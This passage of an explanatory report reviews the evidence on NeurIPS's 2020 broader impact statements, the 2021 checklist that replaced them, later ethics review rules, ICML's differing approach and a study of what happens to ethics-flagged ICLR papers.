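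It is harder to tell whether the statements trivialized ethics. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that the many very short statements could be a sign that they did, but a short statement might also come from someone who takes ethics seriously and has little to say about a theorem. To test the prediction properly, researchers would need to know what authors and readers came to believe about the task. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) finds a similar problem in that field, concluding that researchers underuse such statements and frequently fail to engage with the ethical implications of their work.

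### What the authors said about writing them

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), of the Montreal company Element AI, surveyed researchers anonymously for *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*. They circulated the survey through email lists, chat channels and social media. Fifty people responded, of whom 37 had submitted a paper to NeurIPS. The respondents chose to take part, and nobody checked whether they resembled NeurIPS authors in general, so the percentages are only rough indications.

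Most of those who submitted spent less than two hours on the statement. About 84% wrote it with their co-authors and no outside help. Ashurst and colleagues cite the remaining 16%, six people in a group of 37, as authors who reached out for support, and count this in favor of coordination.

The survey gives some support to several of the proposed causes of harm. Almost 90% of submitters found it unclear how reviewers would judge the statements, and more than three-quarters believed that the statements had not counted at all. When Abuhamad and Rheault asked what would have helped most, 92% chose examples. Almost half said the task had not been challenging, and 43% were confident that their statement was adequate. These last two results seem to contradict the claim that the task is difficult, though people may not recognize the difficulty of a question after working on it for an hour.

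The statements also suggest that authors were confused about their purpose. Ashurst and colleagues found some who considered only new kinds of harm, some who looked only a few months ahead, and some who wrote about whether others could reproduce their results. Others rigidly followed four bullet points in the conference's template. The time needed to write a statement probably mattered as well.

There is less evidence about institutional pressure. Around 39% of the papers had at least one author from industry, so any pressure from companies could have affected a large share of the statements. Authors working only in industry opted out slightly less often than academics (7% against 11%), but the 7% represents eight papers. A company that wanted to hide a risk would also not need its researchers to opt out, because they could write about something else.

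### Predictions that the statements cannot test

Ashurst and colleagues say that the statements' text is a poor guide to negative attitudes and polarization. The survey is a better guide to attitudes, and some respondents were hostile. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another called the statement a burden on overworked researchers. Supporters said that it made researchers reflect, and some of them found the thinking the most valuable part. Respondents split 56% to 44% against "broader impact" as the way to frame the requirement, but rejecting the framing doesn't necessarily mean opposing the requirement. There was no earlier survey for comparison, so the results can't show whether the requirement turned anyone against responsible research or polarized researchers.

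A false sense of security is a belief, so testing for it would mean asking readers what they thought of a paper's risks before and after reading the statement. The unintended signals are hard to test for a similar reason. Most surveyed authors worked without outside help, perhaps because they thought ethics was the individual researcher's job, but they might equally have been short of time.

The largest gap in the evidence is whether the statements changed what researchers did. Nanayakkara and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it was too early to know whether they would affect later research. The closest recent evidence is about ethics flags at another conference, ICLR. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) found that authors left the criticized methods and procedures unchanged in 83% of 446 resubmitted papers. However, a flag is a reviewer's objection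 to a particular paper, whereas every author had to write a statement in 2020. Prunkl and colleagues expected the habit of reflection to build up over time, but NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after a year, so nobody can compare researchers' first attempts with later ones under the same rule.

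## The recommendations and how NeurIPS changed its rules

Prunkl and colleagues thought the problems they had listed could be overcome. They offered 13 "tentative suggestions" in four groups: transparency, guidance, incentives and deliberation. They said a conference should introduce or keep a broader impact requirement only if its benefits outweigh its risks and drawbacks, and that the research community should judge this through continuing public debate.

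### The four groups of measures

The transparency measures address the 2020 rule's unclear purpose and opaque procedure. Organizers would explain why they want the statements, set expectations about length, format and scope, and tell authors how reviewers assess a statement and whether the result affects acceptance. Prunkl and colleagues also wanted established benchmarks for judging statements, because review boards often disagree about similar research.

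Prunkl and colleagues recommended guidance for authors who don't know how to write impact statements, which is a difficult task. Conferences would develop their own tools and example statements, offer training, and give authors access to AI ethics experts willing to comment on drafts. They would also give reviewers instructions. Prunkl and colleagues saw a trade-off, since very prescriptive guidance could produce boilerplate and too little could produce poor statements.

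The incentives are meant to encourage authors to write good statements. Reviewers could comment on statements, or conferences could even reject papers with unsatisfactory statements. Experts from outside machine learning would help assess them. Conferences could also award prizes for the best statements and encourage authors to cite good ones, since researchers want citations.

Under the recommendations on deliberation, organizers would collect feedback, publish their own evaluation and release data on the quality of statements, the influence of employers and the attitudes of researchers. Another recommendation in this group, to reduce the legal and reputational consequences of admitting a risk, is the only one aimed directly at institutional pressure. It is also the vaguest of the 13, because Prunkl and colleagues say only that the community should discuss it with the people affected. They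 propose nothing specifically for authors' own biases, although an outside expert might notice a risk that a biased author had dismissed.

### The 2021 checklist

On March 26, 2021, five weeks after the article appeared, that year's NeurIPS program chairs, Beygelzimer and colleagues, replaced the separate statement with a paper checklist, which had questions on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact. One question in the 2021 template was "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?"

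The chairs had read authors' responses to a survey about the 2020 conference, followed the December 2020 workshop on broader impacts, looked at what other conferences did and talked to researchers inside and outside the field. They concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they wrote about it. The article probably did not cause the change, since the chairs did not mention Prunkl and colleagues, had been planning for months and had already piloted the checklist with volunteers. Some of the article's ideas may have reached them through the workshop, which Ashurst helped organize.

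Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021) named the article in *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines*, another reform from that year, as one of three sources that had called for more structure and transparency. The guidelines set out the criteria for the ethics review, which NeurIPS had not made public in 2020.

The case for the checklist rests mostly on timing and flexibility. The chairs put the questions in the paper template, hoping authors would see them early enough to think about them before the deadline. Authors could discuss a harm wherever it fit best, for example next to the experiment that revealed it, which addresses the worry that a separate section makes ethics look like an afterthought. The chairs also told reviewers to reward authors for being open about harms, and a "no" on the checklist was not a reason to reject a paper.

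The first objection to the new rule concerns the page limit, which rose from eight pages to nine but now had to cover any discussion of impacts. The chairs encouraged authors to use the extra space for societal impacts, but authors could fill it with another experiment. Discussion of impacts now competed with the science for space as well as for authors' time, which Prunkl and colleagues had warned about under the 2020 rule.

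### What authors did with the choice

Far fewer papers discussed their impacts after the change. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 of them, or 33%. In 2020, about 90% of papers had attempted one. About a fifth of the 768 put the discussion only in an appendix.

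The search could have missed discussions that used other words. Liu and colleagues read 12 of the 1,566 papers without a match and found no discussions, but that is a small sample. Even if one in five of the 1,566 contained a discussion, fewer than half of all papers would have one. NeurIPS made the discussion optional, removed its heading and counted it toward the page limit all at once, so it is harder to tell which change mattered most.

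The remaining statements weren't especially good, which suggests that the fall didn't mostly remove empty ones. Liu and colleagues read 231 of them closely. Authors proposed a way to reduce a harm in only 11% and carried one out in 2%, although the ethics guidelines called for mitigation. In 36%, they discussed positive impacts, which the checklist didn't call for.

Some individual cases show how authors could satisfy the form without saying much, though they are not necessarily typical:

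- The authors of one paper that used data from monkeys answered "N/A" to the checklist question about IRB approval. An ethics reviewer wanted more detail on how the researchers had obtained the data. In the 2026 checklist, the equivalent question covers only human subjects, so "N/A" could be literally correct and still leave the concern open.
- In the text of another paper, the authors wrote that "as a theoretical work, we do not anticipate any potential negative societal impacts".
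- The authors of a paper on clustering, a way of sorting data into groups, acknowledged that such methods can raise fairness and privacy problems, but expected their own work to add no new ones.

### The 2021 ethics review

NeurIPS kept the ethics review and greatly expanded it in 2021. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that there were 105 ethics reviewers that year. The ordinary reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions (2.9%), whereas only 13 papers had reached the ethics reviewers in 2020. Much of the increase came from the chairs' decision to send the ethics reviewers every flagged paper, not only those with strong technical reviews, because they wanted the process to be "educational, not prohibitive".

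The chairs accepted eight papers on condition that the authors make changes, and all eight eventually gained final acceptance. They rejected one because its authors could not realistically make the changes in time. A separate track for datasets and benchmarks rejected another paper partly for ethical reasons. Most other authors received only advice, and they responded to 31% of the ethics reviews.

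Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. Two-thirds of the reviews recommended adding material, and 6% recommended removing something. Whenever authors replied, they were open to at least some of the suggestions. But most of these papers were accepted, because the reviews of 215 rejected papers were not public, and the authors replied before the decisions were made.

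The larger problem was deciding which papers to flag. As part of a wider experiment on the consistency of reviewing, NeurIPS had two independent committees judge each of 882 papers. Of these, 23 were flagged by at least one reviewer on the first committee and 22 by at least one on the second. Both committees flagged only three of the 42 different papers, or 7%.

If the two committees had flagged papers at random, they would have agreed on fewer than one paper on average, so their flags carried some information. Still, a paper flagged by one committee had only about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other, so whether a paper got an ethics review depended heavily on who read it.

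Reviewers flagged some papers by mistake, either because the results were badly presented or for plagiarism, which the chairs had wrongly listed as an ethical issue on the form. Reviewers also missed papers they should have flagged. Late in the process, the chairs searched the submissions for keywords and found papers on face and voice generation, as well as papers that used datasets their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons.

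The specialists also disagreed with each other on whether there was an ethical issue in 26% of the papers that had two ethics reviews, and both saw none in about 35%. Prunkl and colleagues had predicted this inconsistency from the record of IRBs, and it appeared even though NeurIPS had published criteria by then. Bengio, Raji and colleagues recommended better guidance, more training and an automatic search for common problems.

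They also reported that the pointers authors gave in the checklist to relevant parts of their papers were not enough for ethics reviewers, who often had to read the whole paper in a short time. They noted that a designated section on negative impacts makes their review easier, though it doesn't catch everything.

### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS has kept the basic design of 2021. In its main track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors that they do not need a broader impacts section but should still consider negative impacts. They can discuss these anywhere in the paper, within the nine-page limit.

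The checklist has become stricter. The NeurIPS (2026) paper template has 16 questions, and authors must justify each answer in a sentence or two. These justifications were optional in 2021. NeurIPS rejects papers that lack a checklist without reviewing them, and publishes the answers with accepted papers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes a 2024 NeurIPS trial of a language-model assistant that checked authors' answers and suggested improvements.

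The impact question now covers both positive and negative impacts, as the 2020 statement did. NeurIPS made this change sometime after its 2023 conference. The 2023 question, quoted in Jessica Hullman's *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), covered only negative impacts.

The guidance on this question also addresses a problem with the 2020 rule, which exempted work too general to have a particular application. Authors must now point out a harm if there is a direct path to it. For example, someone who improves the quality of generated images should mention deepfakes, but someone who finds a faster way to train any neural network need not. This test is easier to apply, but it excludes the more remote effects that broader impact statements were partly meant to identify.

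NeurIPS also added a Code of Ethics, which its *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) introduced as a minimum standard for all papers. By 2026 the code covered pay and consent for research participants, the use of withdrawn datasets, and harms such as surveillance, discrimination and fraud. It bars research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Authors who break the code can lose their publication even after the conference. Most of its firm rules, such as paying participants at least the local minimum wage, concern narrow impacts. Its guidance on broad impacts is mostly to consider and communicate the risks.

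Reviewers flagged 362 papers in 2022 and 395 in 2023, according to *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2023 Ethics Review Process* (2023). In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes their work as a second round that is neither disciplinary nor punitive. Ethics reviewers still only advise and cannot reject a paper, though the program chairs can in extreme cases.

Ordinary reviewers can also count ethical problems against a paper. The handbook's scoring scale reserves the two highest scores for papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations. Reviewers may ask for revisions or recommend rejection over clear concerns, and the handbook's examples of these include failing to discuss how a method could be misused. In principle, omitting that discussion can now hurt a paper's chances of acceptance more than a poor impact statement could in 2020.

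### A different choice at ICML

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another of the field's largest meetings, moved in the opposite direction. In 2023 it used guidelines based on the NeurIPS checklist. For its July 2026 meeting, it required a separate impact statement that did not count toward the page limit, and it worded this rule almost the same way as the 2020 NeurIPS rule.

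ICML also supplies two stock sentences that authors may copy when their work has only the familiar consequences of advancing machine learning. In effect, authors who use them state that their work has many possible consequences but none worth singling out. ICML warns authors that the statement will be visible if someone later flags the paper. Its rule makes the discussion easy to find and doesn't count it toward the page limit, but an author can comply in seconds, whereas a NeurIPS author who answers "N/A" has to explain why.

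In *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (September 2025), Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues argued that NeurIPS should reconsider its approach. They called the checklist "long and tedious" and complained that it doesn't reach readers and makes ethics look like bureaucracy. The complaint about readers is weaker now that the answers are published with the paper, although they come at the very end.

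Their evidence is from music research rather than NeurIPS checklists, but it is relevant to the choice between the two designs. One music conference offered an optional extra page for ethics, and 28% of the 2024 papers used it, close to the 33% at NeurIPS in 2021. Another required a statement, and 49 of 50 papers on AI had one. Most of these statements covered funding, consent and data sources, as the conference's instructions had suggested. Requiring a statement seems to get authors to write one, but what they write depends on what the organizers ask for.

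Hullman, who worked on both Nanayakkara's and Liu's studies, proposed another approach. She would have authors discuss impacts alongside earlier research and cite experts who have already studied the harms, since machine learning researchers know how to review literature but may have little training in ethics. Her proposal resembles Prunkl and colleagues' idea of using citations as an incentive. A commenter on her post objected that authors would copy the same few references from paper to paper, and that researchers would race to write the critique everyone had to cite.

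The commenter also suggested exempting half the papers at random and looking for a difference a year later. One year may be too short for harms to appear, but NeurIPS could at least learn whether the requirement changed what authors did next. It already runs randomized experiments on its reviewing. A trial would also test Prunkl and colleagues' condition more directly than the 2021 consultation did, since the chairs learned what authors wanted but did not publish a comparison of benefits and drawbacks.

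### Whether flags change the research

The best evidence on what happens after an ethics flag comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes its reviews of rejected papers. In September 2026 Nishi and colleagues reported on 2,498 flagged ICLR submissions, of which 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. They searched for later versions of these papers, checked the likely matches by hand and found 446 resubmissions.

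| Change related to the ethics concern | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None that they could observe | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly in the wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| In methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The first two rows cover the 83% of cases in which the methods and procedures at issue did not change. In 25 review histories they read in full, authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. One of the three researchers they interviewed compared review to a "coin flip".

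The study covers one conference, and only 3 of the 25 researchers invited for interviews took part. It also misses projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, and abandonment could be the strongest effect of flagging. But some of the 17% may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons.

Some flags don't call for a change in method, so the 83% also isn't a failure rate. At NeurIPS in 2021, neither specialist saw an ethical issue in about a third of the flagged papers they reviewed, and ethics reviewers mostly asked for more discussion. If the ICLR flags were similar, many authors who changed only the wording may have done what a specialist would have asked. Nishi and colleagues did not separate sound flags from mistaken ones.

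Even so, the eight conditional acceptances of 2021 required authors to make changes before publication, whereas authors can take a rejected paper to another conference where nobody knows about the flag. Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier flags confidentially when they resubmit. They also propose an ethics review before the full paper, while researchers can still change the design, which would address the late timing that Prunkl and colleagues identified.

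### Which recommendations NeurIPS adopted

The table compares the 13 recommendations with what NeurIPS has done since 2021. A match does not mean that NeurIPS acted because of the article.

| Recommendation | Status | What NeurIPS did |
|---|---|---|
| Explain purpose and expectations | Adopted | Explained the aims of the checklist and gave guidance on each question |
| Make the procedure transparent | Adopted | Published ethics review criteria and rules on who decides |
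| Set benchmarks for assessment | Partly adopted | Wrote a Code of Ethics, but no clear standard for a good impact discussion |
| Guide researchers | Partly adopted | Gave examples of harms, but no model statements in the checklist |
| Guide reviewers | Adopted | Issued ethics guidelines and instructions on flags |
| Connect researchers with other experts | Partly adopted | Let authors of flagged papers respond to ethics reviewers, but only after submission |
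| Include impacts in peer review | Partly adopted | Told reviewers to consider the checklist, though "no" is generally not a reason to reject |
| Involve outside experts | Adopted | Recruited ethics reviewers from other disciplines for flagged papers |
| Encourage citation of good statements | No evidence found | |
| Award prizes for statements | No evidence found | |
| Hold public deliberation | Adopted | Surveyed authors, hosted a workshop and published accounts of the ethics review |
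| Publish data on how the rule works | Partly adopted | Released figures on flags and ethics reviews, while outside researchers studied the statements |
| Reduce legal and reputational costs | No evidence found | Told reviewers to reward openness, which does not protect authors from employers or lawsuits |
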